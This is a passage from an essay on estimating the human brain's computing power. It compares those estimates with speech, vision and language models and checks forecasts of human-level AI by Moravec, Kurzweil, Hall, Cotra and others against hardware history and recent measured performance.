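| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 | 0.0001% |
| Classifying 10 images per second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 | 0.001% |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 | 0.01% |

Drexler invited readers to substitute their own estimates of the share of the brain each task uses, because his conclusion holds even if the shares are far off. For the early stages of vision, he thought a share above 10% or below 0.1% would be hard to defend. Anyone who thinks the brain needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s has to believe that transcribing speech uses less than a millionth of the brain. A millionth of the brain's neurons is about 86,000, fewer than in the inferior colliculus, a small relay on the way to the auditory cortex.

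This is a better argument than the one from chess because it leaves room for error, and because three tasks would all have to use implausibly little of the brain for it to fail. Its weakness is that the machine's version of a task can be much narrower than the person's. Drexler meant the share of the brain that would do only what the machine does. For translation, he counted vocabulary, syntax and idiom but left out any wider understanding of the text. Anatomy is little help in estimating such a share, because nobody can identify the neurons that translate a sentence without understanding it. If people need understanding to translate and the machine does not, the machine might be doing a very small part of what the language areas do.

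Drexler concluded that a 10^15 FLOP/s computer probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity, and in his judgement exceeds it by a factor of ten or more. He limited the claim to raw capacity because none of the three systems could do anything outside its own task.

### Thirty years of speech recognition

Comparing speech recognition programs is one way to test how much such estimates depend on the choice of program. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could understand any English speaker who kept to a vocabulary of several thousand words. Moravec reports that it ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, for a total of about 10^8 instructions per second. Deep Speech 2 used roughly ten times as much computing power.

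OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, uses far more. Its large version takes in 30 seconds of sound at a time, divides it into 1,500 steps and runs a network of about 630 million parameters on each step:

2 × 630 million × 1,500 ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^10 operations per second

Comparing the steps with one another and writing out the words brings the total to about 8 × 10^10 operations per second. If each task uses 0.1% of the brain, which is Drexler's figure, the three programs give estimates of 10^11, 10^12 and 8 × 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain.

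The estimate rose about 700-fold because the programs did more of what a listener does. Whisper can handle accents, background noise and a large vocabulary that Sphinx II could not have managed. It also works in nearly a hundred languages, more than any listener knows, so some of its computing may not be needed to match one person. It still leaves out much of listening, such as noticing that a speaker is joking or about to cry.

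Chess programs came to need less computing power to play at a fixed standard, while speech programs needed more as the standard rose. Both things happen in every field. An estimate of the brain's computing power is therefore likely to be too low if it is based on an early program that does only part of the task, and too high if it is based on the first program to do all of it, because nobody has yet had time to make that program efficient.

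### From image classifiers to the visual cortex

Carlsmith tried to account for the part of the task that a program doesn't do. He started from EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 network that takes about 10^9 operations to classify a photograph. Its top five labels include the right one 95% of the time, about as often as a trained person's did on similar pictures. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as Drexler's figure for Inception.

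Some evidence suggests that these networks and the visual cortex work in similar ways. Units in a network's early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons in the primary visual cortex do. In one study of monkeys, a model built on a network trained only to classify photographs explained 51.6% of the explainable variation in those neurons' firing, compared with 49.8% for a network trained directly on the recordings. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that make neurons in a later visual area fire more than natural pictures do. The resemblance is partial, since both models in the monkey study left about half of the explainable variation unexplained.

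Carlsmith's formula includes a factor for the extra computing a network would need to classify images as well as a person does in every respect:

whole-brain figure = 10^10 × extra computing ÷ share of brain

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used for classifying | Share of brain's neurons | Extra computing | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
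| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of the primary visual cortex alone | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Like Carlsmith, Drexler assumed that classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex, but his estimate of 10^13 is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Carlsmith's middle estimate. A factor of 100 comes from the extra computing, which Drexler did not include. The rest comes from the visual cortex's assumed share of the brain. Drexler used a tenth, while Carlsmith went by neuron count and allowed for as little as a hundredth.

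The computation needed to fully match human vision is the least certain number in the formula. Carlsmith's factor of ten allows for sharper images, since the network takes in about 150,000 values and the optic nerve has a million fibres. The factor of 100 roughly matches the computation used by a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. The factor of 1,000 includes a further factor of ten that he admits he made up.

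He had reason to allow for a large gap. Object-recognition networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, than on the standard tests. People also recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including about 5,000 individual faces on average. In one experiment that showed pictures for a fifth of a second, networks did better than people on undistorted pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones. Finding every object in a scene, which people do without effort, takes more computing than naming the main one. EfficientDet-D7, a network designed to find objects efficiently, uses 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

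It is also uncertain how much of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, as Carlsmith's comparison with a wheelbarrow suggested. The visual cortex seems to help track the layout of a room, predict what will happen next and guide movement, and it continues to learn. When people see a rotating pattern flash in two positions, activity in their primary visual cortex also represents the positions in between, which never appeared on the screen. A simple image classifier does none of this. Drexler agreed about the later stages of vision, where he thought the overlap between network and brain shrinks and then disappears.

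The retina avoids much of this problem, but it differs from other brain tissue, so even a perfect model of it would leave the scaling ratio uncertain. For these three reasons, Carlsmith gave functional estimates less weight than his count of neurons and synapses.

He did take the image classifiers as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. A figure well above 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex, which he found unlikely. The comparison is less useful for choosing a value, since the table's lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 30,000.

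### A language model of 2026

Language models can write programs, translate, answer science questions and plan work, so comparing the brain with them covers many more abilities than comparing it with an image classifier. The computation needed to run them is also easy to calculate if the developer publishes the model's size.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K2.5, whose parameters it released for anyone to download in January 2026. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has about a trillion parameters, divided into groups called experts, and selects a few groups for each token. Only 32 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, each needing two operations:

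2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token

A person talks at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. At that speed the model uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per second.

| Speed | Tokens per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A person talking | 3.3 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Bottom of the classic range | 16 | 10^12 |
| A typical speed for a chatbot | 50 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Top of the classic range | 1,600 | 10^14 |

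At the speed of speech, the model uses a fifth of the computing power in the lowest classic estimate for the brain and about one five-hundredth of that in the highest. This figure leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the length of the text, and in a very long document it can exceed all the model's other computation.

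Speaking speed may be the wrong standard, because people think between sentences and the model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Comparing whole tasks avoids this problem. If the model writes a million tokens during a programming job that takes a person eight hours, it performs 6.4 × 10^16 operations, or about 2 × 10^12 per second over the eight hours. Reading files and long stretches of earlier text would add to this, perhaps severalfold, but the result would still be near the bottom of the classic range.

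Estimating the whole brain's computing power from this figure again requires guessing what share of the brain's work the model does. The speaking-speed figure gives 2 × 10^12 if the share is a tenth, and 2 × 10^13 if it is a hundredth, as Drexler assumed for translation alone. Both results are within the classic range, but these shares are no better supported than Moravec's figure of a thirtieth.

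The model is better than any one person at some things and worse than most people at others. It writes fluently in many languages, produces text faster than anyone can type and can answer questions on almost every academic subject. Moonshot reported that the model answered about 88% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which experts in the relevant field had scored about 70%. Some of its parameters must store facts beyond what any one person knows, so a model with only one person's knowledge might need less computing power.

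A language model can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and it can drift from its goal during a long project. It usually needs many more examples than a person to learn something new. Its parameters stay fixed during use, so what it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it as text. It can interpret images, but it doesn't constantly control a body, a task that occupies much of the brain and for which robots need separate networks.

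Chess shows how uneven the comparison is. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known case of a language model reaching competition level by reasoning about moves in words. If Kimi K2.5 wrote 10,000 tokens about a single move, it would use 6 × 10^14 operations, slightly more than Deep Blue used in three minutes by Moravec's rating and about 27,000 times what BT4 needs. A general-purpose system can use far more computing on a task than a specialized network needs. Much the same is true of people playing chess, and even more so of people doing arithmetic.

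The best closed models can do more than Kimi K2.5, but their developers don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. About 10^12 operations per second is demonstrably enough for the many tasks that Kimi K2.5 does well. The abilities it lacks might need a better program, more computing or both, and we can't tell which from how much computing it uses.

The model also needs far more memory than its computation per token suggests. It uses about 3% of its parameters for each token but must keep all of them in fast memory, because the next token may use a different set. Drexler compared this to the brain, which also activates different tissue for different tasks. He noted that selecting experts in this way could increase a network's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little effect on the amount of computation it does. If the brain works similarly, its number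 of synapses is a better guide to how much it can store than to how much computing it does at any moment.

### What it takes to train the model

The figure of 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token applies to a finished model. Finding good values for its parameters takes far more computing, because the training program has to run the model on an enormous amount of material and adjust the parameters after each batch. For each token it first runs the network forwards to make a prediction, then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. This takes about three times as many operations as running the network alone, or six per active parameter. Moonshot reports about 30 trillion tokens of training material:

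6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

A computer running at 2 × 10^11 operations per second, the model's rate at speaking speed, would need about 900,000 years to do this, and one at the top of the classic range would need about 1,800 years. These figures leave out later training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Smaller systems have the same gap between the computation needed to run them and to train them. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Drexler estimated that a 10^15 FLOP/s computer could train the image and speech systems in his comparison in hours and the translation system in weeks. A child needs years to learn such tasks, but also learns many other things in that time.

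Developers pay the training cost once, however many copies they run. Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning, so that every robot would leave the factory already trained. Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI systems in general. He thought that even very expensive training need not prevent cheap use, because any number of systems can share the cost.

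A brain can't copy what another brain has learned, so each person has to learn from experience, starting from whatever evolution has built in. At 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first 20 years, one-hundredth of the computing used to train Kimi K2.5. By that age a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, tens of thousands of times less than the model's training material. The brain also learns while it works, so an estimate of the computing needed to match it has to include this learning, which is left out when we count only the computing used to run a model with fixed parameters. Leaving it out matters little if learning only doubles the computing needed, as several of Carlsmith's experts thought. But if learning as efficiently as a person takes much more computing at each step, estimates based on running today's models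 are too low.

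## What the estimates predicted, and what happened

Forecasters can turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date by comparing it with the falling price of computing. In 1998, Moravec charted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy in each year since 1900. He then extended the trend to find the year it would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain.

He used the price of a home computer because he didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate a person. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for physics problems that nothing else could solve, while human labor was plentiful and cheap. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, for example when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

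The same reading takes one line of arithmetic:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(brain figure ÷ what the money buys today)

Moravec wrote that a typical AI program of 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. If $1,000 bought roughly that much, his estimate for the brain was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings away. He put the doubling time at two years for the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, $1,000 would buy the estimated computing power of a brain in 2033, 2024 or 2016, respectively, while Moravec's published prediction was the 2020s.

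### What a thousandfold error does to the date

A large error in the brain figure changes the predicted date relatively little, because computing power grows by repeated doubling. A thousandfold error shifts the date by only the time it takes computing power to double ten times.

| Error in the brain figure | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
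| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years |

At the growth rates Moravec observed, computers would take only 7 to 13 years to get from the bottom of the classic range, 10^12 operations per second, to the top, 10^14. This explains why forecasters have tolerated such rough estimates of the brain's computing power.

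An error in the doubling time can shift the predicted date more. Moravec needed 17.6 doublings, so if each took two years instead of one, the date would be almost 18 years later. If prices stopped falling, it would never come. Moravec knew that engineers had predicted an end to progress before. In the mid-1970s they warned that chip features could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, and by 1996 engineers were giving similar warnings about 0.1 micrometres. He expected the pace to hold, or even quicken as new kinds of component took over.

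### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec had been making such forecasts since 1974, when he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second. He recalled in 2004 that he had also charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and 1 cent in 1970, halving about every 18 months. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, and a million of them wired together might reach 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

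No such project appeared. By the end of the 1970s he was forecasting a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began basing his forecasts on ordinary computer prices instead.

*Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations per second. It predicted that if the price of computing kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. (In 2004, Moravec recalled the second forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.) Ten years after the book, his estimate for the brain was ten times higher, but he still expected a home computer to match it before 2030, because data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster.

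The dates predicted in the 1970s depended on spending that never happened, so they can't be checked strictly, though anyone who relied on them would have been wrong by decades. The later predictions are about prices, so they can be checked against the historical record.

### Kurzweil's date and Hall's three human equivalents

Kurzweil started from a higher brain figure and expected faster growth. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) reports a forecast Kurzweil made in about 2001. It predicted that a $1,000 computer would match Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, by 2023, and that the same money would buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049. For that to happen, computing power per dollar would have to double about every nine months from 2023 to 2049.

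J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a 2007 book on the future of AI, turned the disagreement about the brain into three versions of a unit called "human equivalent processing power", which he described in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (2009). The Minsky version is 10^11 operations per second, about the speed of a top-end personal computer in 2007, because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held that existing computers were fast enough. The Moravec version is 10^13.5, midway between Moravec's two published figures. The Kurzweil version is 10^16, for a machine that simulates the firing of neurons.

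Hall assumed that computing power at a given price grows by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316, every decade. A 10^5-fold gain over the PC of 2007 would then take 20 years, so cheap machines would reach Kurzweil's level in the late 2020s. Hall favoured Moravec's estimate and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2020.

Two years after the book, he thought this had been too cautious. Graphics cards had reached a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500. At that price, 10^13.5 operations per second cost about $8,000, which a determined hobbyist could afford.

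### What the hardware did

Supercomputers reached the forecast speeds on time or early. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. This met the forecast in *Mind Children* about six years early and at a lower price. In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L became the first supercomputer to exceed 10^14 operations per second. Moravec had said in 1998 that the biggest machines would be more than powerful enough to match the human brain within a decade.

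In the late 1990s, Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. His upper bound for the brain's computing power was much higher, at 10^17. He expected supercomputers to reach it in 2015 if their power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18. The American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018.

Single chips took longer to reach 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia's V100 passed that speed in 2017 and cost about $10,000. In 2018 the RTX 2080 Ti, Nvidia's graphics card for home computers, also passed it and cost $1,000 to $1,200. Both chips reach 10^14 only with 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most neural networks. The first home graphics card to pass 10^14 with ordinary 32-bit numbers was the RTX 5090, released in 2025 at a list price of $2,000.

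In 2026 a mid-range graphics card, the RTX 5070, can do 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its list price is $549, although shops have often charged more.

| Forecast | Computing power and price | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004, for $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a home computer | Before 2030 | 2018 with 16-bit numbers, 2025 with 32-bit |
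| Kurzweil, about 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | 2023 | About a hundred times too little in 2023 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10^13.5 for $1,000 | About 2020 | 2020 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10^16 in a cheap machine | Late 2020s | Not by 2026 |

The dates for cheap machines are based on the price of the graphics card alone, and a complete computer costs several hundred dollars more. Nvidia's largest data-centre chips reach about 10^16, but only with four-bit numbers, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars.

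Hall gives $30 million as the 2007 price of a Blue Gene machine that performed a little over 10^14 operations per second. Over the next 18 years, the price of that much computing fell to $549. That is a factor of about 55,000, or one halving every 14 months, while Hall's rule predicted a factor of about 32,000. But part of the fall came from accepting less precise arithmetic than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rate supercomputers.

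Whether Moravec's 1998 forecast came true depends on whether one counts the graphics chip or only the main processor. A graphics chip is fast only when it does the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Moravec's MIPS ratings came from benchmarks meant to reflect how fast most programs run, including their use of memory. On such tests, a good desktop processor of the mid-2020s reaches a few hundred thousand MIPS, several hundred times less than 100 million. The power of desktop processors has doubled about every three years since 1998, much slower than the yearly doubling he saw at the time.

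Counting the graphics chip is reasonable for AI, because neural networks mostly do the kind of arithmetic it does well. In the peer commentary of 1998, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be general-purpose. He guessed that $20 reprogrammable chips could replace Deep Blue's 256 chess processors for under $6,000. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might not last, citing modems, whose work was moving from special chips into ordinary software. For neural networks the advantage has lasted, and it is the main reason the forecast succeeded.

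### Speed or knowledge

Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power in 2005, but nobody had a program that could make one behave like a person. Correct hardware forecasts were therefore not enough to predict when AI would arrive. Moravec's prediction also depended on his claim that intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power".

The economist Robin Hanson challenged this claim in March 1998. Moravec's evidence was that programs for chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved along with the computers that ran them. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because progress there seemed limited by processor speed. They had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program contained, and they attributed slow progress to the amount people had to encode. If they were right, faster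 computers would not speed up their work, and Moravec had generalized from the fields that supported his claim.

Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what people do well is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether all that knowledge could be gathered as quickly as computers got faster. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would matter if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous machines, but held that computing power was then the "pacing factor".

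Hanson also asked why, on this view, funders shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out the consequences in a simple model. He assumed that a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, that the computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. If the funder dismisses seven-eighths of them and spends the savings on faster machines, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers left, it is ready in year 14.

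Moravec doubted that ten people could finish in time, because progress takes much trial and error, and getting lucky requires enough "lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model left out the quantities needed to settle this: how many trials success requires, what each one costs, and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. If adding people did not make each person less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

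Later history partly supports both views. Language models need vast knowledge, as Hanson's researchers said, but a program extracts it from trillions of words of text instead of people encoding it by hand. This takes so much computing that acquiring knowledge depends on computer speed, which fits Moravec's view better. But the models also depended on learning methods that researchers had not yet invented in 1998, and on a supply of digital text that hardly existed then. Nobody could have used a chart of computer prices to predict when either would become available.

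### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of the forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. His central claim is that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. The amount needed should fall as knowledge grows, so at some point the rising amount available will be enough, but nobody can predict when from the amount available alone. On this view, a precise figure for the retina doesn't help predict the date, because it measures the computing that evolution used, which is a poor guide to what engineers will need.

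Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet no one would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the 20-watt figure doesn't help predict the date. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that the computing comparison seems more sensible only because people know less about it.

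The imagined Moravec replies that an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of hardware progress. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, because the forecast would still contain no information about the other two quantities. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also argues that if engineers could match biology whenever they had as much computing power, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been much better at matching the vision and agility of a spider. A partial answer, from Moravec's account of the period, is that robotics researchers couldn't get time on those supercomputers.

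The energy comparison shows that equal use of a resource is not in itself a reason to expect equal ability. But computing power has some value as a predictor, because since about 2010 AI systems have become more capable in a fairly regular way as their developers used more computing to train them. No similar rule connects ability to wattage. This pattern doesn't show that AI should reach human ability when its computing power matches the estimate for the brain, and nobody had evidence of this pattern in 1988.

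Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec predicted human-level AI in about 2010, but in *Mind Children* that date is for a $10 million supercomputer with enough raw power. A heading in the book gives 40 years for human equivalence, which means 2028, and Moravec wrote that he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50. Moravec's other writings support the defenders. In his 1998 paper, he said that the supercomputers of the following decade would be powerful enough for human-level AI but that anyone was unlikely to use them for it, and he expected machines to match the last human skills within another half century.

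The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), which he prepared for an interview. He calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and speaks of Moravec's "vindication". He also asks whether Moravec would still extrapolate from the retina today, or would instead estimate from training computation, data or the efficiency of algorithms.

The correction about 2010 is fair and removes the essay's main example of a failed prediction, but it doesn't affect the argument about missing quantities. Moravec's dates for AI look good in 2026 partly because capable systems appeared once cheap chips reached his figure. But he had expected robots to advance from lizard level to human level, and the systems that came first instead write and program well, while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. A forecaster can be right about the decade and wrong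 about how AI will develop, and we can't tell from one such success how much of it was luck.

### Cotra's estimate of training

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the computation needed to train one, which is much larger. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, used comparisons with the brain to estimate how many operations it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

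For the main version of the estimate, she supposed that the AI would be a neural network needing about as much computing per second as a brain, with some allowance for inefficiency. Then:

training cost = operations per second × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The middle term, which she called the horizon, is how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. It might be seconds for predicting the next word and months for running a business. A horizon a thousand times as long means training takes a thousand times as much computing. Errors in the brain figure also grow at this step, because a larger network needs more examples and more computing for each one.

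Cotra combined three horizons with three other comparisons, giving more weight to those she found more plausible. These were her middle estimates for the methods of 2020:

| Comparison | Operations to train |
|---|---|
| What one brain computes while a person grows up, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
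| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 |
| Everything that animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10^41 |

She then projected how much computing a developer could afford, from trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods. The essay *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

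Yudkowsky considered this the same mistake with a different biological quantity. He noted that AI forecasters have always tended to give a date about 30 years away, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt. He also objected to the assumption that better algorithms would merely halve the computing needed every two or three years. He argued that this assumption implies a programmer with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, a Go program from about a decade later, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He thought no amount of extra computing power would have made those methods work, because the field had changed its approach in between.

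The weakest number in Cotra's report did turn out to be the one for algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's comparison of the forecast with data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra had assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200% a year. She had relied largely on one study of image classifiers and had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other. With growth in hardware and spending included, effective computing grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she had expected.

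A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and just under 10 years at 10.7 times a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The brain comparisons mattered much less. According to the review, the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by about one year. Because growth is so fast, errors about the brain affect this kind of forecast even less than they affected Moravec's, but errors about the growth rate matter just as much.

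The review also finds that the change of approach Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026, since progress had mostly followed measurable trends within deep learning. But he had also argued that the true date would be earlier than Cotra's, and the evidence has supported this. In 2022, Cotra moved her middle estimate from the 2050s to 2040.

### From brains to measured performance

Cotra now works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and her recent forecasts start from METR's "time horizon" rather than from the brain. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 the longest horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to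 66 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by December. She added that METR might be unable to measure this, because the best models could already do most of its tasks and harder ones would be difficult to create. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

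Other forecasters have done the same. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the development of AI, first used the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could take over software engineering. It later added the speed-up that engineers get from AI and the growth of AI companies' revenue. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. He was estimating when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also bases its argument on revenue, METR's graph and what AI systems can and can't yet do.

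Some of these models keep part of Cotra's structure by treating computing power as a driver of progress. But measured performance has replaced the brain as the basis for the forecast's end point, because it can be checked every few months. Extending METR's trend gives a date for any chosen task length, but someone still has to justify which length would match a human worker. Cotra points out that few tasks are truly a year long, since people usually divide a big project into pieces that take weeks. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, or it might fail because nobody had kept track of the whole plan.
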